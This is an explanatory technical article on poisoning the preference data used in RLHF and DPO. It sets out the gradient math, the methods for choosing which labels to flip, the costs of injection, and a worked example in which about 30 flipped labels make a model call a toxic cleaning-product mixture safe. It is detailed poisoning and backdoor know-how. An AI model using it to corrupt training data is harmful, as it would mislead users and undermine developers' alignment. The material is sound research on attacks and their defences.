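# Poisoned preference data: deliberate label flips and whether robust alignment losses defend against them

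## Preference labels, honest mistakes and deliberate flips

Developers turn a raw language model into a usable assistant partly by showing people two answers to the same prompt, asking which is better, and training the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of these judgements. Its simplest form is the label flip, in which someone records the worse answer as the better one and leaves the prompt and both answers unchanged. Honest annotators also produce many wrong labels, and researchers have designed training losses, often called robust, to tolerate them. A loss that tolerates honest mistakes can still fail when someone deliberately chooses which labels to flip.

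### From a comparison to a trained model

A preference pair is a prompt $x$, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as the winner $y_w$ and the other as the loser $y_l$. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a widely used set of such pairs, by having crowdworkers chat with a model. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. For a separate part of the data, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Workers could also say how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and gave every remaining label equal weight, so careless judgements count as much as careful ones in training.

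Training needs a rule that links labels to quality. Most of the work on this subject uses the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. So even in the idealised model some labels go against the higher-scoring answer, without anyone having misread or mis-clicked.

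In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that scores answers, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. They then train the language model to score well. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$; researchers call this the policy. The training goal is to maximise

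$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The second term measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the goal above has an exact solution: the best policy for a reward $r$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ divided by a normalising factor $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward factor $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels.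 What remains is a loss that involves the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma(z)\big], \qquad z = \beta\,\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big), \qquad u(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $u(y)$ is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the probability of answer $y$, and $z$ is the margin, which measures how strongly the model in training favours the labelled winner over the loser, relative to the reference model and scaled by $\beta$. Training starts at $z = 0$ on every pair and raises $z$ where it can. Each update weights a pair by $\sigma(-z)$, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly count for more.

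A label flip swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, which turns $z$ into $-z$. If the model already orders a pair correctly with a margin of 2, the pair's gradient weight is 0.12 with the honest label and 0.88 with the flipped one. The flipped label's weight is about seven times as large, and it acts in the opposite direction. Plain DPO cannot distinguish a pair the model has yet to learn from a pair with a wrong label.

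Most theorems about poisoned preferences assume a simplified model, the log-linear policy, in which

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top \psi(x,y)\big)$$

and $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numerical features of the prompt and answer. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suggest a way to picture this: remove the last layer of a language model, treat the output of everything below it as $\psi$, and let $\theta$ be the weights of the last layer. The margin then becomes a straight-line function of the parameters. In the notation of Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, it is $z = \beta(\theta^\top v - b)$, where $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ is the feature difference between the answers and $b$ is the reference model's own log-odds for the winner. A full language model changes its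 features as it trains, so results for the log-linear case carry over to it only as a guide.

### How often honest annotators disagree

Annotators agree on two-way choices more often than the 50% expected by chance, but not by as much as one might hope. The table draws on the comparisons of Reddit summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), on HH-RLHF, and on *Safe RLHF* (2023), whose crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately. It also includes a later check from *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which compared HH-RLHF labels with the choices of 50 online participants.

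| Source | Who agrees with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other, hardest pairs | about 65% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other, easiest pairs | about 80% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other, after discussion | about 95% |
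| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with Anthropic researchers | about 63% |
| Wu | Online participants with existing HH-RLHF labels | 56.1% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.00% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.53% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.65% |

Agreement rates mean little without the number of options. In *SocialArena* (2026), all three annotators agreed on 39.18% of items, but they had four labels to choose from, and random guessing would have produced agreement on 6.25%.

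These figures can be converted into error rates if we assume that every pair has one right label and that two annotators each get it wrong independently with probability $e$. They then agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so 72% agreement implies an error rate of about 17%, and 63% implies roughly a quarter. Published estimates are similar. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the noisy share of the preference pairs in use at 20 to 40%, and *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports of over 25% inconsistent feedback in HH-RLHF. But "noisy" in such estimates means that a label differs from some reference judgement, such as an expert's, and the assumption that each pair has one right label is doubtful. An early RLHF paper,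 *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), already warned that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs were similar.

The best evidence on why annotators disagree comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined individual votes instead of the usual majority label. It used MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators for each. After excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences, it found that annotators preferred opposite answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The team then read samples of the disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes for one pair. Length was the most common cause (38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref, 44% in HelpSteer2),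 and formatting and vague prompts were also frequent. Two annotators who disagree because one wants a shorter answer have both labelled correctly. Made-up facts and other faults in the answers played a part in 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and even there annotators often disagreed because they weighed a fault differently. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly separates noise, which comes from lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, from differences of belief and experience, which it treats as signal worth keeping.

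Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a dataset with one anonymous label per judgement cannot show why annotators disagree. If votes on a pair split evenly, everyone may be guessing, half the population may firmly prefer each answer, or everyone may consider the answers equal but have been forced to choose. All three produce the same labels, so no statistical test on the labels can separate them. Asking the same person twice helps distinguish guessers, who contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, from people with firm opposing tastes, who never contradict themselves. Letting annotators abstain reveals the ties. Neither method exposes an annotator who deliberately reverses labels the same way each time, because that person looks just like someone with an unusual but settled taste.

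### Four models of how labels go wrong

Proofs and experiments need an explicit assumption about where the wrong labels come from. The common assumptions can be ordered by how much freedom they give to whatever or whoever corrupts the data.

| Error model | What the corrupting party knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Nothing: chance does the flipping | Nothing: every label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of reversal |
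| Pair-dependent flips | Nothing by design: errors follow features such as answer length | Nothing by design: the probability of reversal varies from pair to pair |
| Chosen flips | At worst the full dataset, the features and the training method | Which labels to reverse, up to a flip budget of $K$ |
| Data injection | The same as for chosen flips | The text of new or rewritten prompts and answers, and their labels |

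Chowdhury and colleagues study random flips. They assume that each true label is reversed independently with the same probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$, and that the learner knows $\varepsilon$ (in practice, developers tune it on held-out data). Under these assumptions, the errors are spread evenly across the data. Correct labels therefore remain the majority on any subject with a fair number of pairs, and a noise-correcting loss can correct for how much the wrong labels distort the average.

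In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators' error rate depends on what they are reading, because long answers tire them and convoluted text confuses them. In their model, each intended label flips with a probability $\varepsilon_{\tilde{x}}$ specific to the pair of answers. If the recorded label would have probability $p$ without flips, its probability with them is $(1-\varepsilon_{\tilde{x}})\,p + \varepsilon_{\tilde{x}}(1-p)$. A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_{\tilde{x}}$ from the answers' length, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under the language model) and the model's own reward scores. The paper mentions malicious alteration as one possible source of flips, but the regression's features do not include the subject of the prompt. The regression would therefore have little information for identifying the flips if an attacker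 reversed labels on one subject, on answers of ordinary length and difficulty.

Two experiments appear to conflict on whether it matters which pairs are mislabeled when the overall error rate is the same. Gao and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model on labels with three kinds of error: uniform flips, flips concentrated on close calls, and flips due to a faulty scorer. At equal rates, all three did similar harm. Wu trained reward models after reversing 30% of the labels and found that the choice of pairs made a large difference. In the smaller model, reversing the pairs with the narrowest reward margins changed the preferred answer in 40% of comparisons, nearly as many as the 44% from flipping half of all labels at random. Reversing the pairs with the widest margins changed 23%. The results likely differ because all of Gao and colleagues' error models leave the right label more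 probable than the wrong one on each pair, whereas Wu reversed every label in the selected group, so most labels there were wrong.

Yang and colleagues define a label-flipping attack without probabilities. The attacker selects any set of at most $K$ out of $N$ preference pairs and reverses their labels. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) argue that the most realistic attacker of this kind is a malicious annotator, who can set labels freely but cannot change the prompt or the answers. They assume the attacker sees the whole labelled dataset, though a hired annotator would normally see only their own share. This assumption favours the attacker, which is appropriate for a worst-case analysis.

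A single annotator can supply a large share of the data. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their most prolific crowdworkers, roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each. The team spot-checked the workers' writing but did not filter anyone by agreement on labels. An attacker could also alter labels after annotators submit them, and the annotators might not notice. Wu secretly switched the chosen answer in 200 trials and asked participants to justify "their" choice. They failed to detect 91% of the switches. Participants could not see the two answers side by side at that point, which made the switches harder to catch, but real annotators usually don't get to review their choices.

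Data injection removes the remaining limits on an attacker. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes it as appending poisoned examples to the original dataset. Other attackers rewrite examples already in the dataset. Someone who only flips labels has to work with the existing pairs, so if no prompt mentions a subject, they have no labels on that subject to flip.

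Learning theorists drew similar distinctions for classification decades ago. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, showed that learning is possible despite independent random label errors at any rate below one half. Later work let the rate vary between examples, which *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) treats as Massart noise. Malicious noise, in which an adversary may rewrite a random fraction of the examples, labels included, is far harsher. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a learner can tolerate a corrupted fraction only about as large as the error allowed in its final result. Under "nasty" noise the adversary also picks which examples to corrupt, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that this is at least as hard to learn from.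 With chosen flips, the adversary also picks the examples but changes only their labels.

### What an attacker may want

An attacker might only want to make the model worse. This requires weakening the preference signal generally by flipping labels on many kinds of prompt, and ordinary quality tests have a fair chance of detecting the damage.

A narrower attack steers the model on one topic, for example by making it recommend a certain product or give false answers about a certain medicine, without trying to change its behaviour elsewhere. Yang and colleagues state the general problem as an optimisation in which the attacker fixes a target policy and looks for the smallest set of flips that makes training end within a small tolerance of it. The attacker generally needs fewer flips when the target is closer to the policy that honest data would produce, but the number also depends on whether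 flipping the existing pairs would move the model towards the target.

A backdoor is bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase that the attacker knows and ordinary users never type. Testers who do not know the trigger see a normal model. Planting a new trigger requires writing it into prompts, which is data injection. An attacker who can only flip labels can at best choose a word that some prompts already contain and reverse the labels on those prompts alone, but a word that common may also appear in a tester's questions.

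### A dataset of 1,000 pairs

A small example shows how much the error models can differ. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, 50 of them about mixing household cleaning products. In each of these 50, one answer warns of the toxic gas and the other says the mixture is fine. Honest annotators prefer the warning every time. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the other 950 labels are also correct.

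If 30 labels flip at random, the topic, which makes up 5% of the data, receives 1.5 of those flips on average, and about 97% of its labels stay correct. It receives none in roughly a fifth of such draws. The chance that random flips at this rate reverse half of the topic's 50 labels is less than one in a billion billion.

If an attacker instead chooses which 30 labels to flip, and picks them all from the 50 on cleaning products, only 20 of those 50 (40%) still favour the warning. The error rate over the whole dataset is still 3%.

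Suppose, as a simplified case, that the 50 pairs share one feature difference $v$, that no other pair involves it, and that the reference model starts out neutral. The DPO loss is then smallest when $\sigma(z)$, with $z$ now measured in favour of the warning, equals the share of labels that favour the warning. Random flips give a margin of about 3.5, so the trained model firmly prefers the safe answer. The chosen flips give $-0.4$, so it leans towards telling people that the mixture is fine. Reversing the preference takes only 26 flips, a bare majority of the 50. If annotators had already mislabelled 17% of the topic's pairs, the error rate implied by the 72% agreement above, another 17 flips on its correctly labelled pairs would be enough.

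Overall accuracy would barely reveal the attack. A model that got every question about cleaning products wrong and everything else right would still score 95% on a test set with the same mix of subjects. The error rate is also the same in both datasets, so a noise-correcting loss that assumes a single flip rate would use the correct value, $\varepsilon = 0.03$, for both.

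## How an annotator can steer a model by choosing which labels to flip

In the cleaning-products example, all 50 pairs shared one feature difference, so the attacker needed only 26 flips for a majority. Real preference pairs differ in many features, and a flip that changes one preference also affects others. To steer a model precisely, an attacker has to predict the combined effect of many flips. This is easy for log-linear DPO because each flip changes the training signal by a fixed amount that the attacker can compute before training.

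### What one flip does to the gradient

Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters $\theta$ against its gradient. With the honest label, pair $i$ has the loss $-\log\sigma(z_i)$, where $z_i = \beta(\theta^\top v_i - b_i)$ and $v_i$ is the pair's feature difference. Its gradient is

$$g_i(\theta) = -\beta\,\sigma(-z_i)\,v_i.$$

A flip reverses the signs of both $v_i$ and $z_i$:

$$g_i^{\text{flip}}(\theta) = \beta\,\sigma(z_i)\,v_i.$$

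Each gradient depends on the current parameters through $z_i$. The difference between them does not, because $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$ for every $z$:

$$g_i^{\text{flip}}(\theta) - g_i(\theta) = \beta\big[\sigma(z_i) + \sigma(-z_i)\big]v_i = \beta v_i.$$

Yang and colleagues build their attack on this identity. Because of it, the honest and flipped weights add up to 1 both at a margin of 2 (0.12 and 0.88) and at a margin of $-1$ (0.73 and 0.27).

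Since $-\log\sigma(-z) = -\log\sigma(z) + z$, flipping the label on pair $i$ adds $z_i$ to the honest loss, and $z_i$ is linear in $\theta$. Training on poisoned labels is therefore the same as training on honest labels with a constant push towards the answers that honest annotators rejected. Each pair can add this push only once, and only away from the answer that honest annotators preferred.

The size of the push, $\beta\|v_i\|$, is the same whichever answer is labelled the winner. A defender can therefore compute it from poisoned data, and Yang and colleagues later used this to design defences that trim the most influential pairs.

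### From a target to a set of flips

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular parameters $\theta^\dagger$. Yang and colleagues take the DPO loss summed over all pairs and add a penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, for moving away from the reference model's parameters. The total loss $L$ is then strongly convex, so it has a single minimum, where the gradient is zero. If the attacker flips the labels of the pairs in a set $F$, the gradient at any $\theta$ becomes $\nabla L(\theta) + \beta\sum_{i\in F} v_i$.

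Let $g^\dagger = \nabla L(\theta^\dagger)$ be the gradient of the honest loss at the attacker's target. It measures how hard the honest data pull the parameters away from that target, and it is zero if honest training would have ended there anyway. Training on the flipped labels ends exactly at $\theta^\dagger$ when the flips cancel this pull:

$$\beta\sum_{i\in F} v_i = -g^\dagger.$$

This reduces the training question to vector addition. The attacker has a fixed list of vectors, one for each preference pair, and looks for the smallest subset that adds up to a given total.

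The cleaning-products example is a simple check. In it, 50 pairs share the feature difference $v$, and the attacker wants the trained model to have margin $m$ in favour of the safety warning. Without the penalty term, $g^\dagger = -50\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,v$, and the attack takes $50\,\sigma(-m)$ flips. Leaving the model with no preference between the two answers ($m=0$) takes 25 flips, and the margin of $-0.4$ from the earlier calculation takes 30. Making the model firmly prefer the dangerous answer ($m=-2$) takes 44.

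With several features, flips can also cancel each other's side effects. Suppose one feature records whether an answer recommends a certain brand and another records its length. Honest annotators preferred a longer answer without the recommendation in one pair, so $v = (-1,\ 0.5)$, and a shorter answer without it in another, so $v = (-1,\ -0.5)$. Flipping only the first label pushes the model towards recommending the brand and writing shorter answers. If the attacker flips both, the length effects cancel and only the push towards the brand remains. A well-chosen set of flips can have a narrower effect than any single flip in it, which makes the damage harder to notice on general tests.

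The same arithmetic limits the attacker. If a feature takes the same value in both answers of every pair, its entry in every $v_i$ is zero, and no set of flips can push the model along it. The attacker may therefore be unable to reach even a target close to the honest result.

An attacker can rarely find flips that add up to exactly the required total, but doesn't need to. Yang and colleagues show that if the flips miss the total by at most $\epsilon$, the trained parameters end up within $\epsilon/m_L$ of the target, where $m_L$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss. A small miss therefore keeps the model close to the target unless the loss is too flat.

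### How many flips a target takes

The theory assumes that each answer's feature vector has length at most 1. A feature difference then has length at most 2, and one flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. To cancel a vector of length $\|g^\dagger\|$, an attacker therefore has to make at least

$$|F| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g^\dagger\|}{2\beta}$$

flips, or $(\|g^\dagger\| - \epsilon)/(2\beta)$ if a miss of $\epsilon$ is acceptable. In the cleaning-products example with $m=-0.4$, this bound equals the true answer of 30 if $v$ has length 2. If $v$ has length 1, the bound drops to 15, but the attack still takes 30 flips.

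Developers cannot rely on lowering $\beta$ alone to protect a model. Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ may take more flips. But the part of $g^\dagger$ that comes from the preference data also contains the factor $\beta$, and in the example $\beta$ cancels out completely.

Similarly, the attacker needs more flips in a larger dataset, but roughly the same share of the labels, if the new pairs resemble the old ones. $L$ is a sum over pairs, so the honest pull at the target then grows in proportion to the dataset.

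The simple bound is reached only when all the flips push in the same direction. Vectors that point in different directions add up less efficiently, and Yang and colleagues use this to prove that some budgets cannot succeed, whatever search method the attacker uses. Let $B$ be the size of the largest single shift, and let the coherence $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two shifts, so that $\mu=1$ means that some two are parallel and $\mu=0$ means that all are at right angles. No attack with $K$ flips can get within $\epsilon$ of the required total if

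$$(\|g^\dagger\| - \epsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

Suppose a target's honest pull is ten times $B$, with no tolerance for error. The condition then rules out budgets below 10 flips if $\mu = 1$ and below 100 if $\mu = 0$. Yang and colleagues measured coherences of 0.807 and 0.263 on two subsets of a real preference dataset, for which the smallest budgets that the condition does not rule out are 12 and 19 flips, respectively. An attack is also ruled out if $\|g^\dagger\| - \epsilon > \sqrt{K}\,\|V\|$, where $\|V\|$ is the spectral norm of the matrix $V$ of all the shifts, which is the most that $V$ can stretch a vector of length 1.

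These certificates are of limited use to a developer. Each concerns one target, and a developer doesn't know which target an attacker has chosen. Computing $g^\dagger$ also requires the honest labels, and the developer doesn't know which labels are honest. Since $\mu$ depends on the two most similar shifts in the dataset, a single pair of near-duplicates brings it close to 1, where the condition is no stronger than the simple bound. The two conditions also miss some budgets that are too small for the attack to succeed.

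### Searching for the flips

There are about 100 million ways to choose 7 pairs out of 50, and more than $10^{19}$ ways to choose 10 out of 401. Yang and colleagues note that deciding whether any set of flips reaches the target is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. With a single feature, the task is the subset-sum problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

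This hardness gives models limited protection. It applies to guaranteeing an answer in the worst case, but an attacker needs only one set of flips that comes close enough. Yang and colleagues propose two ways to search for one.

Their greedy method starts with the total shift the flips must produce. It picks the pair whose shift lines up best with that total, subtracts that shift, and repeats with the remainder. This is fast, but an early choice can be wrong when many shifts are similar. If all shifts have the same length and some set of $K$ flips reaches the target, the method provably finds that set when the coherence $\mu$ is below $1/(2K-1)$. For 10 flips, the coherence must be below 0.053. It was far higher in the real data, where the guarantee covered one or two flips. In practice the method worked well beyond its guarantee. On artificial vectors with a coherence of 0.197, the proof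 covers three flips, and accuracy declined only gradually after that.

The lattice method works with all whole-number combinations of the shifts. These combinations form a regular grid, and there are standard tools for finding a grid point near a given location. A label cannot flip twice, so the method adds a penalty that discourages coefficients other than 0 and 1. If the penalty is too strong, the method returns too few flips, and Yang and colleagues prove that no single penalty strength is right for every dataset. The method also requires a lot of computation when there are many pairs, so they used it on real data only with 50 pairs.

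The tests on real preferences used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 768 features from the small language model DistilBERT. They first flipped a random set of labels and then defined the target as whatever those flips would produce, so a successful attack always existed. With 7 hidden flips among 50 pairs, the lattice method recovered all 7 in 0.69 seconds, and the greedy method did so in 0.00014 seconds. With 10 hidden flips among 401 pairs, the greedy method made more mistakes on a random subset than on one selected for low coherence.

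After retraining on the 50 pairs, the attacked policy was 0.224 away from the honest one. In other runs, attacked policies were about 0.012 away from their targets. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the distance to the target in those other runs hardly changed even when the search missed many of the hidden flips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets. The experiments confirm that the search works when a solution exists, but they don't show how often one exists for a target that an attacker would want, such as a model that recommends a certain product.

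### Making an attack cheaper

Much of the difficulty in the search comes from the fact that each label is either flipped or not. Kusaka and colleagues remove this constraint by assuming the attacker can set the probability $q_i$ that the label on pair $i$ favours the first answer. This is close to reality if several people label each pair and the attacker controls some of their labels. They analyse the reward model in RLHF, with $d$ fixed features and a trainable last layer. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix whose $N$ columns are the pairs' feature differences.

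The reward model fits the data best when the label probabilities and the model's own predicted probabilities give the same total once each is multiplied by $\Phi$. The labels therefore affect the trained model only through $\Phi q$, and two sets of labels with the same $\Phi q$ produce the same reward model. An attacker who already has labels $q_A$ that achieve the goal can look for cheaper ones with the same effect. If $q_O$ are the original labels and $\zeta$ is the change to them, the problem is

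$$\min_\zeta \|\zeta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(q_A - q_O), \qquad 0 \le q_O + \zeta \le 1.$$

The norm $\|\zeta\| = \sum_i |\zeta_i|$ is the expected number of flips. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and ordinary optimisation software can solve it.

The attacker must satisfy $d$ equations, one per feature, using $N$ unknowns, one per pair. If there are at least as many features as pairs, and no pair's feature difference is a linear combination of the others, only the original attack satisfies the equations, so the number of flips can't be reduced. If there are many more pairs than features, many different sets of label changes have the same effect. The attacker can then drop flips that cancel each other, or replace several flips on similar answers with one flip on very different answers. Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features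 to a fixed list never reduces the number of flips needed to reach a given target.

They bound the minimum cost from both sides. Write $\Delta = q_A - q_O$ for the starting attack and $P\Delta$ for the part of it that the features can register, where $P = \Phi^{+}\Phi$ is a projection and $\Phi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Phi$. When the cost counts flips, the minimum is at least

$$\frac{\|P\Delta\|_2^2}{\|P\Delta\|_\infty},$$

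where the denominator is the largest single entry of $P\Delta$ in absolute value. The upper bound is the cost of a mixture of $P\Delta$ and $\Delta$, or of $\Delta$ alone if that is lower. The mixture is there because $P\Delta$ may call for probabilities below 0 or above 1. For ordinary flips, which turn a label completely, the mixture generally consists of $\Delta$ alone, so the theorem guarantees no saving. On artificial data the cost of $P\Delta$ was nevertheless a good estimate of what an attacker could achieve whenever it was lower than the original cost, and it was about three to four times the lower bound.

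Each real label must be either flipped or intact, so the attacker rounds the solution. Rounding distorts the attack less as the dataset grows, because a linear program of this kind always has an optimal solution in which at most $d$ of the $N$ labels are only partly flipped, and $d$ becomes a small fraction of $N$. In the artificial tests, the attack needed fewer flips once pairs outnumbered features by about five to one. With one label per pair and enough data, rounding changed the trained preferences only about a tenth as much as the attack itself had.

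Kusaka and colleagues then tried the method on language models. They started from RLHFPoison, an attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers, and looked for a way to get the same effect with fewer flips. They trained the models with DPO and measured how much longer their answers were than those of a model trained on the original labels.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
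|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The reduction in flips tracks the ratio of training pairs to model features, as the theory predicts. There was no reduction on a third dataset, which had 3,056 training pairs and was tested with models of at least 3,072 features. On HH-RLHF, the attack with fewer flips also had less effect on all three models, and only half the effect on Phi-3.5-mini, so some of the apparent reduction came from a weaker attack. Even the largest reduction, from 8,040 flips, still left about 5,600.

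### Adding pairs instead of flipping labels

Someone who can write new preference pairs is not limited to the feature differences found in existing pairs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses data injection by an attacker who can produce a pair with any desired feature difference. This attacker doesn't have to search for an effective subset of existing pairs, because the paper constructs successful attacks from many copies of a single pair, or from two halves that differ only in which answer comes first.

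The price is volume. For single prompts and answers, Nika and colleagues show that an attack on RLHF can succeed with at most about

$$\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2N\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.28}$$

added pairs, where $N$ is the number of honest pairs, $\omega^\dagger$ holds the weights of a reward model that produces the target policy, and $\lambda$ again sets the strength of a penalty on large parameters. If $\omega^\dagger$ has length 1, this is about seven added pairs for every honest one. Their corresponding figure for DPO also grows in proportion to $N$.

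Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that an attacker must add a number of pairs that grows linearly with the dataset. But the formulas are upper bounds on the number needed, so a smarter attack might use fewer. The lower bound that Nika and colleagues prove for DPO subtracts $N$, so it becomes vacuous for large datasets. Linear growth does follow if the added pairs obey the same limit on feature length as the honest ones. Each added pair can then shift the gradient by less than $2\beta$, so the attacker needs more than $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ of them, and $\|g^\dagger\|$ grows with the honest data.

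Where suitable pairs already exist, flipping labels takes fewer changes than injecting new pairs, because each flip removes an honest label and adds a false one. In the cleaning-products example, 30 flips leave 60% of the labels on the topic favouring the dangerous answer. An attacker who instead added copies of those pairs with reversed labels would need 75 to reach the same 60%. Injection is worth the extra changes when the dataset has no suitable pairs to flip, as with a missing subject or a new trigger.

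Nika and colleagues also find that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model, since the DPO penalty pulls the parameters back towards the reference. This is weak evidence for choosing DPO on security grounds, because the comparison rests on the lower bound that subtracts $N$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, that bound is uninformative unless the target's parameters are more than 210 units from the reference. The standard DPO loss omits this penalty, so $\lambda = 0$ and the bound is always uninformative.

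### What the attacker has to know

All three analyses assume far more knowledge than a hired annotator would normally have.

| Analysis | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Up to $K$ existing labels | All pairs and honest labels, the features, the reference model, $\beta$, $\lambda$ and the target's parameters |
| Kusaka and colleagues | The probability of each label | All pairs and original labels, the reward model's features, and a target reward or an attack to make cheaper |
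| Nika and colleagues | Any number of new pairs | The honest dataset, the reference policy, the training method, and how to write a pair with any feature difference |

This knowledge lets an attacker flip fewer labels and avoid side effects, but crude steering doesn't require it. An annotator who wants a model to call a dangerous mixture safe can recognise the relevant prompts by reading them and flip every label on the subject. Without the features, that person can't work out how many flips are enough or what else the flips will change.

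An annotator can also do damage out of self-interest, by misreporting their preferences so that the model suits them better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies this problem in Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that learns from several annotators with different tastes and tries to serve them all. It proves that in the worst case, even with a large dataset, a single strategic annotator can bring the policy's social welfare close to zero although a much better policy exists. This is a worst case for one method, so it doesn't tell us what one annotator could do to ordinary DPO.

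### When the features change during training

A language model that trains all its layers has no fixed list of features. Flipping a label still adds the margin $z_i$ to the loss, because that step depends only on the logistic function. But $z_i$ is no longer a straight-line function of the parameters, and the shift in the gradient becomes

$$\beta\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

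This formula, which Yang and colleagues derive, is exact, but its value changes as training moves the parameters. An attacker can evaluate it at the target and choose flips that make the gradient there zero. This requires a separate gradient computation for every pair and gives a weaker guarantee than in the log-linear case. Training could stop at the target, but because a neural network's loss is not convex, it may stop somewhere else. For the same reason, a nearly zero gradient at the target no longer guarantees that training will end near it.

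If only the last layer of a reward model trains, each flip similarly shifts the gradient by a constant vector $v_i$, now computed from the reward model's features and without the factor $\beta$. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores in a separate stage, so a flip's effect on the language model is less predictable than its effect on the reward model.

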